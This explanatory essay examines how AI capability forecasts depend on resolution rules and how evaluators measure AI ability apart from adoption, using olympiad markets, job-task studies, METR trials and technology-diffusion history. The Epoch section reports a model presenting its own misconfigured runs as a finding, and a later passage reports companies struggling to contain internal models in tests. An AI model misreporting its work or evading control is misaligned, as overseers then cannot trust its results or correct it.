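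One participant suggested that the committee relax its conditions, since their purpose was presumably to make results verifiable and the IMO had now verified Google's proofs. Thaman replied that nobody can waive agreed criteria after the fact. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the Challenge's committee, then disagreed about the purpose. He wanted to promote open-source methods and software for checking proofs, and said the Challenge was "absolutely" meant to require both.

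Buzzard was entitled to set whatever conditions he liked for his own challenge, which was meant to promote a certain way of doing mathematics. The problem arose when the platforms used it to settle a question with a much broader title, about whether AI could do mathematics at a certain level.

People still have to apply such rules, and they tend to do so literally. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, reports that a staff member decides the outcome at Kalshi, while Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Voters on the losing side lose part of their holdings to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote, and the most natural guess is usually the true answer.

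Under such a system, a market can resolve contrary to the facts if its named source is wrong. Polymarket once had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance that had not taken place. Polymarket resolved the market Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Nobody tampered with the source in the Olympiad case, but traders there were also forecasting what a particular source would report. Relying on a source is safe enough when it reliably tracks the event, as an election commission does, but the Grand Challenge had never been set up to track unreleased models.

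Polymarket kept the same two sources for its next market. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows the same rules with new dates, and a Yes price of 82 cents in June 2026. Traders may have expected an open model to win one of the prizes, or some may have read only the title. Only $6,000 had been traded, so the price isn't strong evidence of anything.

### For and against requiring open source

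Yudkowsky saw the problem in 2021, before anyone had placed a bet. He had been willing to put at least 16% on an AI winning the Grand Challenge, until he noticed that the AI had to be open-source before the contest began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a statement count as false even though the technology existed. He had taken the question to be about capability, so he dropped the release condition and restated his forecast to say that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

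His objection describes what happened in July 2025 almost exactly. But traders on Manifold gave a serious defense of the condition when they discussed the market that lacked it. If a company keeps its model private, outsiders have to take its word for how it got the result. Its engineers might adjust the system to suit the problems after seeing them. They might also run many versions and report only the one that succeeded by luck. Anyone can rerun an open-source model that was public before the contest, and its developers can't have adjusted it to problems that didn't yet exist.

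The market's creator accepted the risk of cheating because they could think of no verification rule that would block cheats without also blocking real results like DeepMind's. The year before, DeepMind had announced a silver-medal score of 28 with private systems that took far longer than the human time limit. Leaving aside the time limit, the creator wanted achievements like this to count. The creator also pointed out that if a developer runs many versions and software picks the winner, the whole collection is one bigger AI system. This argument holds only if no person chooses among the versions after seeing the problems.

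The mathematician Terence Tao strengthened the case for strict conditions without discussing any particular company. He asked people to imagine a team leader who gives six students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the students work together, or submits only the best of their six solutions. The leader might also quietly withdraw the team if it does badly. The students would still have written every solution, yet a team that could barely reach bronze under normal rules might reliably reach gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on any AI result whose developers hadn't disclosed their method before the contest.

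*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that almost any high-school student would still score zero with most of this help. Such details matter a great deal for ranking models, but much less for deciding whether AI has become good at olympiad problems. The finer the distinction a forecast has to make, the stricter its conditions should be. A market that pays out at exactly 35 points needs very strict conditions because one lost point changes the result.

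Open-sourcing a model is also only one way to check a claim about it. The IMO's coordinators graded Google's proofs without the model being released. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence lets each organization enter up to three models in its AI track, at most one of which may be unavailable to the public (IOAI, 2026). An organizer who sets the problems and enforces the time limit can rule out most of the tricks that worried the Manifold traders, though a company that runs the model on its own computers could still conceal some human help.

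Metaculus also has a question without the condition, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022). It asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming, and its title didn't mention open source. The question resolved to February 3, 2025, almost ten months before the forecasters' estimate of November 28. The contest takes place in the summer or early fall, so the evidence presumably came from a later test on old problems, which the Grand Challenge's rules would not have allowed.

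Whether a model is "open source" can itself be difficult to judge. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covers several consecutive years. Metaculus resolved the question as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and annulled it for 2026.

For mathematics, the open models took about a year to catch up. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect 42 by a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company. *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported a second perfect score, by a model from Huawei. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models on the same problems. Its report, *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), gives DeepSeek V4 Flash 30 points, one more than a gold medal required that year. DeepSeek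 V4 Flash is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it.

Even this may not satisfy every rule, because Cline ran its own tests outside any official competition, and DeepSeek's model wrote no Lean proofs for the Grand Challenge's computers to check. Some rules also depend on the exact release date. As of July 17, 2026, Moonshot AI had launched its strong Kimi K3 model but had not yet released the weights, though it planned to (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A rule requiring an open model before the contest would probably exclude K3, while one allowing any open model by the end of the year could include it.

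Metaculus users at least forecast these steps separately. In July 2025, the estimates listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) were January 10, 2026, for gold by a publicly available language model and June 21, 2026, for gold by an open-source AI. The difference of about five months is a forecast of how long open-source AI will lag behind publicly available models, which a single question about "AI gold" can't provide.

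### Questions that wait for someone to run a test

An unreleased model can at least settle a question if its developer announces a result. Other questions stay open because nobody has a good reason to produce the result. Metaculus has a much-quoted one on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to be able to do four things:

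- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted by text with people and programs and tried to tell them apart;
- answer Winograd schema questions, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
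- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question was still open in October 2026, although AI models had already scored full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, which is much harder than the SAT. The median forecast on Metaculus, from about 1,800 forecasters, was September 3, 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029.

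Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, thinks the Atari game is the only test AI has yet to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test. But these are three different models, and the criteria require one unified system. A newer model could surely do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but someone would still have to run it through all four tests and publish the results.

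*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to expose the machine. Metaculus's administrators have consulted old Loebner transcripts to decide how tough the questioning should be, so they might not accept an experiment with casual judges. A model could fail the SAT condition even if it answered every question correctly. If it learned from much of the internet, it has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers seldom publish the training data needed to check.

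The main obstacle to the Atari test is that a developer gains little by having its best model learn a 1980s game within a fixed number of hours, especially when the same model must also take the other tests. At least one trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the demand for a unified system. That bet is sensible given the rules, but we can infer little from it about the trader's view of AI.

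The forecast date therefore depends on both what AI can do and whether someone demonstrates it. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that some system could pass all four tests by the end of 2027. If one could, she thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will run the tests by then in a form that Metaculus accepts. Her forecast for the question should be 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A reader who took this as her probability that weakly general AI will exist by then would underestimate it by 38 percentage points.

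Metaculus resolved a related question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as ambiguous on March 14, 2025, without explanation. Only five forecasters had answered, with a median of July 2031. The most likely reason for the resolution is that the contest had not taken place since 2019. A contest that has stopped can't award a medal, however good chatbots get, but it is hard to declare that it never will. The question about weakly general AI avoids this problem because it requires a test of the Loebner *type*, not the medal itself.

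### Why developers hold models back

OpenAI's olympiad model was unfinished. It wrote its proofs in clipped, half-grammatical sentences, and Wei called it an experimental research model. It was probably also expensive to run. Noam Brown of OpenAI said it thinks for hours, whereas the company's first reasoning model thought for seconds. One observer quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* was 80% confident that the run had cost more than $1 million. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said the company was short of computing power, and a company in that position can't offer such a model to millions of customers.

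Cost may be the least durable of these reasons. A year later, Cline put the price of DeepSeek's gold-level run at 12 cents, about 1/140 of the price of the same test with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Safety and security concerns can hold a model back for longer, and they became much more prominent in 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released that November. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

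Mythos 5.2 would count as "publicly available" under Lovre's lenient rule for the 2025 Olympiad, since some people outside Anthropic can run it, but not under a rule that anyone must be able to sign up. The same underlying model is on general sale as Fable 5.2, but if the safeguards block a task, the public version will fail a test that the restricted version might pass. A forecaster who expects AI to find some class of software flaw by a given date has to know which version the rules refer to.

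Anthropic soon went further when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse had improved. What the public will be able to use in early 2027 now depends as much on how fast those filters improve as on how fast the models do.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported a few days earlier that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't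 make it safe. The article relies largely on insiders, so outsiders can't easily tell how much more powerful the internal models are.

Forecasters normally treat an impressive result as a reason to expect a public product sooner, but if developers withhold models because they are too capable, it could be a reason to expect a longer wait. A forecaster who hears that an internal model has become much better at hacking should raise her probability that AI can hack at that level, and perhaps lower her probability that the public will have such a model by next summer. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system to be commercially available.

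Removing the release condition doesn't fully solve this, because a platform can only settle a question using what it can find out. OpenAI and Google wanted the world to know about their gold medals, but a company with a dangerous model, or one it wants to keep from competitors, may prefer to say nothing. Before the 2025 contest, one trader on Manifold said that if people saw an AI that could win gold as a close precursor of powerful AGI, its developer might keep it secret for longer. Brown said that people who work at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. Most platforms resolve a question as No if the developer hasn't disclosed the capability by the deadline.

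## How evaluators measure ability apart from use

A forecasting platform needs a single event that it can check. Economists and AI evaluators usually want a broader estimate of how much of people's ordinary work AI could do, whether or not employers have tried it. They have four main ways to make this estimate.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Raters' judgments about lists of job tasks | Share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up | Any trial of a model on the tasks |
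| Test on real work | Model output on sample jobs, with grades from people | Share of the output that is good enough to use | Most of what surrounds the task in a real workplace |
| Cost estimate | Wages, the accuracy a task needs, the price of an AI system | Share of wages that it would pay to automate | Law, habit, trust and other reasons besides money |
| Usage record | Logs of what people ask AI to do | Share of tasks for which people already use AI | What AI could do if more people asked |

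### Exposure scores

The most cited exposure scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as cashing checks for the patrons of a casino. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. They sorted tasks into three groups:

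- **Not exposed:** an LLM would not save that much time, or quality would suffer.
- **Directly exposed:** a chatbot alone would be enough.
- **Exposed with software:** a chatbot alone would not be enough, but someone could build a tool on top of an LLM that would be.

Eloundou and colleagues then calculated each occupation's exposure in three ways. The low estimate counts only directly exposed tasks, the middle one adds tasks that need software at half weight, and the high one adds them at full weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need software, the estimates are 20%, 40% and 60%.

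On the middle estimate, 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, the share in occupations with at least half exposed ranges from 3% on the low estimate to 49% on the high one. The difference comes from software that mostly had not been written yet.

The raters judged the tasks without running a model on them. They were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this group knew little about many of the occupations. Some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

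Doubts about adoption also seem to have affected the ratings. Both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where an LLM could help in theory but several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, and tasks where rules or norms call for human judgment, such as counseling. The AI researchers who forecast the automation of whole occupations may have had much the same difficulty.

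Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology, and they didn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how others have used their scores, points out that the scores describe an LLM of about early 2023 and that people who use them often leave out the original warnings. Someone who cites the scores in late 2026 as a measure of what AI can do now is relying on a three-year-old guess that was partly about future software.

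### Tests on real work

Giving models the tasks and having people who know the job grade the results is more informative. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* for 6,648 O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that an LLM could cut the time needed by at least a tenth. They collected 12,078 concrete examples of these tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each one. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them.

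A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 is better than that. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the examples, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%. The share of work that "AI can do" therefore falls by more than half when the standard rises from 7 to 9, even with the same tasks, models and graders.

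These averages include some old and weak models. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models gave usable answers to more than 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues calculate that if progress continued at the same pace, the best models would give usable answers to between 88% and 97% of the tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

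Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, so the repair figure covers only work that involves text and doesn't show that AI is better at repair as a whole than at legal work.

The tests were also easier than a real job in some ways. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, whereas an employee might have to find it in old emails or ask a colleague. The models didn't have to open files or work with other software, and their instructions limited them to 700 words.

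In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in 23 fields, including product design and video animation. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human graders compare it with the freelancer's version, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

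In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. It listed about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In the fall of 2025, the best models could produce a usable answer to most of the O\*NET tasks but could complete hardly any of the freelance projects. It is much easier to produce a page of text that a manager would accept than a set of finished files that a client would accept in place of a professional's.

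Even at a 41.3% success rate, a client can't tell in advance which projects the AI will get right. The same rate can therefore be very useful in one field and of little use in another, depending on how long the work takes to check. A client can watch a short animation and reject it in a minute, but finding a hidden mistake in a data analysis may take nearly as long as doing the work again.

### From a high score to a finished job

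The research group Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI could do, using the standards it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

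One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experiment like that could meet most items on a checklist and still be worthless because its main conclusion is wrong.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models did not meet the employee standard either. Eleven tasks from one organization are a small sample. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the test understate how much of the whole job AI can do.

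On long jobs, small error rates add up. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, any mistake spoils the job, and mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing a 50-step job is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. At 95% per step, the chance is only about 8%. To complete 95% of these jobs, it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it cuts the failure rate on 50-step jobs from about 40% to about 5%.

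One of the best-known measures of AI progress is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes people. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in the work, one with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

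Errors don't always compound this way, though. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only about 7 percentage points. If errors always compounded, a model that succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks would succeed on fewer than 1% of tasks ten times as long (0.6 to the tenth power). When Mertens and colleagues analyzed METR's data the same way, the decline was about four times as steep. They think the most likely reason is that METR used software and research tasks with fairly definite right answers, whereas much office work has many acceptable ones. A bug can break a program, but a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Errors also compound less when a model notices and fixes them.

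Because AI's success rate declines only gently as tasks get longer, giving it shorter tasks doesn't make it much more reliable. Through the third quarter of 2025, even the best models in the study by Mertens and colleagues reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

Capability includes reliability. Suppose an AI system completes a bank's 50-step procedure correctly 60% of the time, and the bank rejects it because it needs 95%. The system lacks the capability, so the rejection isn't algorithm aversion. A forecaster who attributes the decision to the bank's conservatism will expect it to change under new management, when the change depends on better AI.

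To tell the two apart, evaluators need to know how reliable the system must be for the job, and the current staff's performance is a sensible starting point. If the bank's employees complete the procedure correctly only 55% of the time, the AI is already slightly better, and the refusal needs another explanation, perhaps that the AI's mistakes are rarer but more expensive. It also makes sense to test the system together with the people who would check its work. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten errors at each step, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step and the success rate would rise to about 95%. The bank would then have to decide whether the system saves enough to pay for the reviewer.

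### Whether automation would pay

Even a perfectly reliable system may cost more than the labor it replaces. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For each visual task, they estimated the accuracy a system would need and its cost, then compared that cost with the wages the system would save. They concluded that the tasks worth automating at the prices of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages employers pay for vision tasks.

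One example is a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and the right software could take over this task, but they would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system would cost. The bakery would decide against the system because of its cost, even though the AI may be fully able to spot spoiled ingredients.

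A chain of 100 such bakeries could save about $1.4 million a year with the same software. So the share of work worth automating depends on firm size and on whether a vendor can sell one system to many firms, as well as on the AI itself. Some of the researchers, writing for the think tank Brookings, expect automation to come in two phases. Firms would first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, causing considerable disruption. Progress would then slow, because automating the remaining tasks requires new business models or much cheaper AI.

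The 23% figure is a poor guide to what LLMs will do because it describes vision systems that each firm had to build or adapt for its own purposes, or pay someone else to. An LLM's developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users. But firms still have to connect the LLM to their own records and procedures, and Mertens and colleagues warn that these "last-mile" costs could be substantial, especially for smaller firms.

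An estimate like this describes a firm that automates whenever doing so saves money. Real firms may hold back for legal reasons or because their staff object, and fear of falling behind leads some to buy AI that isn't worth its cost.

### Records of actual use

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. In March 2026, Anthropic combined its usage records with the exposure scores from 2023 to compare what LLMs could theoretically do in each occupation with what people were using its Claude models for. It called this actual use "observed exposure".

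A task counted only if an LLM could in theory do it and it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gave full weight to tasks that Claude automated and half weight to tasks where it assisted a person. Anthropic then averaged the results across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by its share of working time.

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Among individual occupations, observed exposure was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry workers. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

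Because assistance gets half weight, the 33% could mean that Claude was doing a third of the work by itself or that it was helping people with two-thirds of it. The records also leave out competing products, so a programmer who worked only with ChatGPT would not count. Surveys of firms include other products, but they rarely give this much detail about tasks.

Anthropic's reasons for the difference between 94% and 33% include the limitations of the models, legal constraints, the need for specific software and the need for a human to check the result, so the difference isn't just work that people could give to AI but won't. For instance, the raters in 2023 scored authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do it. An LLM could probably speed the task up, but a pharmacy can't just give an LLM the authority to do it.

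Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence that ability explains a good part of the difference. In computer and mathematical work, their graders found 55.6% of the models' answers usable without edits. One can't subtract this from 94%, because the two studies used different definitions and many of the models tested were older than the ones people were using in March 2026. But if nearly half of the answers needed edits, reluctance can hardly be the only reason people hadn't handed over more of this work.

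The 2023 scores were still a good guide to where people would use AI. Anthropic found that the raters had considered 97% of the tasks in its records feasible. The scores were less useful for predicting jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation through 2034, and its projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. Anthropic found no such relationship with theoretical exposure alone. This is weak evidence for including actual use when forecasting employment, because the bureau's figures are themselves forecasts.

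### METR's trials with programmers

A model can do well on tests without making the people who use it any faster. METR checked this in a 2025 randomized trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

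The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster. Anyone relying on test scores, the developers' opinions or their choice to use the tools would have wrongly concluded that AI saved time, at least for these 16 people.

The finding is now out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

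METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

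Here adoption made ability harder to measure. To find out how much a tool helps, researchers need people willing to work without it, and they become scarcer and less typical as the tool spreads. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they found it useful, but the first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be.

AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it therefore tried to find out how much more value they were producing with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in a few minutes that would otherwise have taken far longer. If the researcher would never have bothered to make the display by hand, the gain in value may be small despite the enormous gain in speed.

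METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from choosing tasks that suit AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures how much more useful one model is than the other, but not how much either adds to what a person could do alone.

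## How long deployment has lagged behind capability

An adoption forecast has to estimate both when AI will be able to do a job and how long deployment will lag behind that. Most estimates of the deployment lag come from the history of earlier technologies, whose lags range from a couple of years to more than a century. The range is wide partly because the technologies spread at very different speeds, and partly because researchers have chosen different start and end points for measuring the lag.

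### The adoption curve

If one plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time, the line usually looks like a stretched letter S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this approach to Zvi Griliches, whose 1957 study followed hybrid corn across the American Midwest. In a typical case, a few people who like taking risks go first, most others follow once the technology has proved itself, and the cautious come last. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

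share of adopters at time t = C / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

C is the ceiling, the share of users who will ever adopt; s is the speed of adoption; and m is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 80%, the speed is 0.5 per year and the midpoint comes eight years after launch. Adoption is then 1.4% at launch, 9.5% after four years, 40% after eight, 70% after twelve and 79% after sixteen. Extending a straight line through the first four years would give a forecast of about 18% for year eight, less than half the 40% in this example.

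Economists have several explanations for the shape. Some think users differ, so a large firm with skilled staff profits from a technology long before a small one does. Others think users influence each other, because each adopter lets the rest see how well the technology works. These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. A price cut will persuade a firm that finds AI too expensive, but a firm that has never seen AI work in its own industry may need an example more than a lower price.

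The curve describes how a technology spreads after people start using it. Before that, the technology may go unused for years, or not reach a country at all. In the example above, adoption takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and it would take just as long if the first customers had appeared thirty years after the invention. The deployment lag includes both the wait before first use and the spread that follows, so a forecaster who uses a historical lag needs to know which of these periods it covers.

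### Two centuries of lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the delay before first use for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its later growth in use. In their model, the first few versions of a technology raise output much more than later ones, so use grows steeply and then settles toward a steady trend. A country whose growth curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. If two countries started at the same time but one uses the technology less, that country's curve has the same shape at a lower level.

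Adoption lags varied widely around the average. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn reported an average lag of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. The lag in their model depends on the cost of adoption, which includes every kind of barrier, so their estimates can't distinguish delays caused by immature technology from delays caused by slow institutions.

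Fink and his coauthors extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some of this apparent acceleration is surely real, but the lags are not all counted from the same stage of development. The 56-year lag for solar power is counted from a 1954 cell at Bell Labs, long before anyone could generate cheap electricity that way, so it includes decades of engineering. The lag for 4G is counted from its commercial launch in Norway, after the engineering was finished. Fink and his coauthors also measure 4G by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

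Extrapolating the trend across all 31 technologies to AI implies a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022. The trend since 1990, which is based on three generations of mobile networks, implies a lag of less than two years.

Neither figure helps much with chatbots, which people in many countries could open in a browser almost as soon as they came out. Most of the uncertainty about this kind of AI is over how widely and heavily people will use it. The logistic curve describes only the share of potential users who have adopted a technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow the curve when their measured use also includes how intensively people use them.

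### Electric motors and telephone switchboards

Case histories can show what people were waiting for, which averages across countries don't. The best-known account of factory electrification is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, shortly before manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly.

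Expensive electricity, a limit of the technology itself, explains part of the delay. Much of the rest came from factory design. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed owners to build lighter, single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But owners with sound steam plants had good reason not to tear them down.

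The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied a narrower task, connecting telephone calls. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began to automate only in the late 1910s and needed decades more to finish. Operators had once made up more than half of its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross found that nearly every other part of the business was tied to the manual switchboard, so AT&T had to adapt both the equipment and its organization before the two worked together. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as costs fell and service areas grew.

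A forecaster in 1895 who had seen an automatic exchange at work would have been right that machines could connect calls. The work of operators still lasted for generations, mostly because of reorganization and cost. (Unions and professional bodies can add further delay.)

### AI in English hospitals

The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale when the National Health Service in England set out in 2023 to introduce AI tools for diagnosing chest conditions, including lung cancer, in 66 hospital trusts. Researchers at University College London who followed the program found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after contracting should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools with patients.

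The tools were already on the market when the hospitals set out to deploy them. The researchers attributed the delays largely to busy clinical staff, old computer systems that differed between hospitals, and doubts among some of the intended users. They studied how hospitals bought and installed the tools, not how much the tools improve diagnosis.

In other cases, deployment is delayed because the AI doesn't work well enough. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, quotes their example of a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. A hospital that declined to use it would not have added to the lag between capability and deployment, because the tool couldn't reliably predict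 sepsis in practice.

Broad surveys of AI use count clinical tools together with much easier uses. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### How many American firms use AI

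Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends about 200,000 businesses a survey that asks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. This raised the figure to between 17% and 18% within a month, a larger increase than two years of actual growth had produced.

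By early October 2026, the figure was 24.6% overall and 27.6% in health care and social assistance, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's data. The bureau then changed its question again because of a presidential order, and asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

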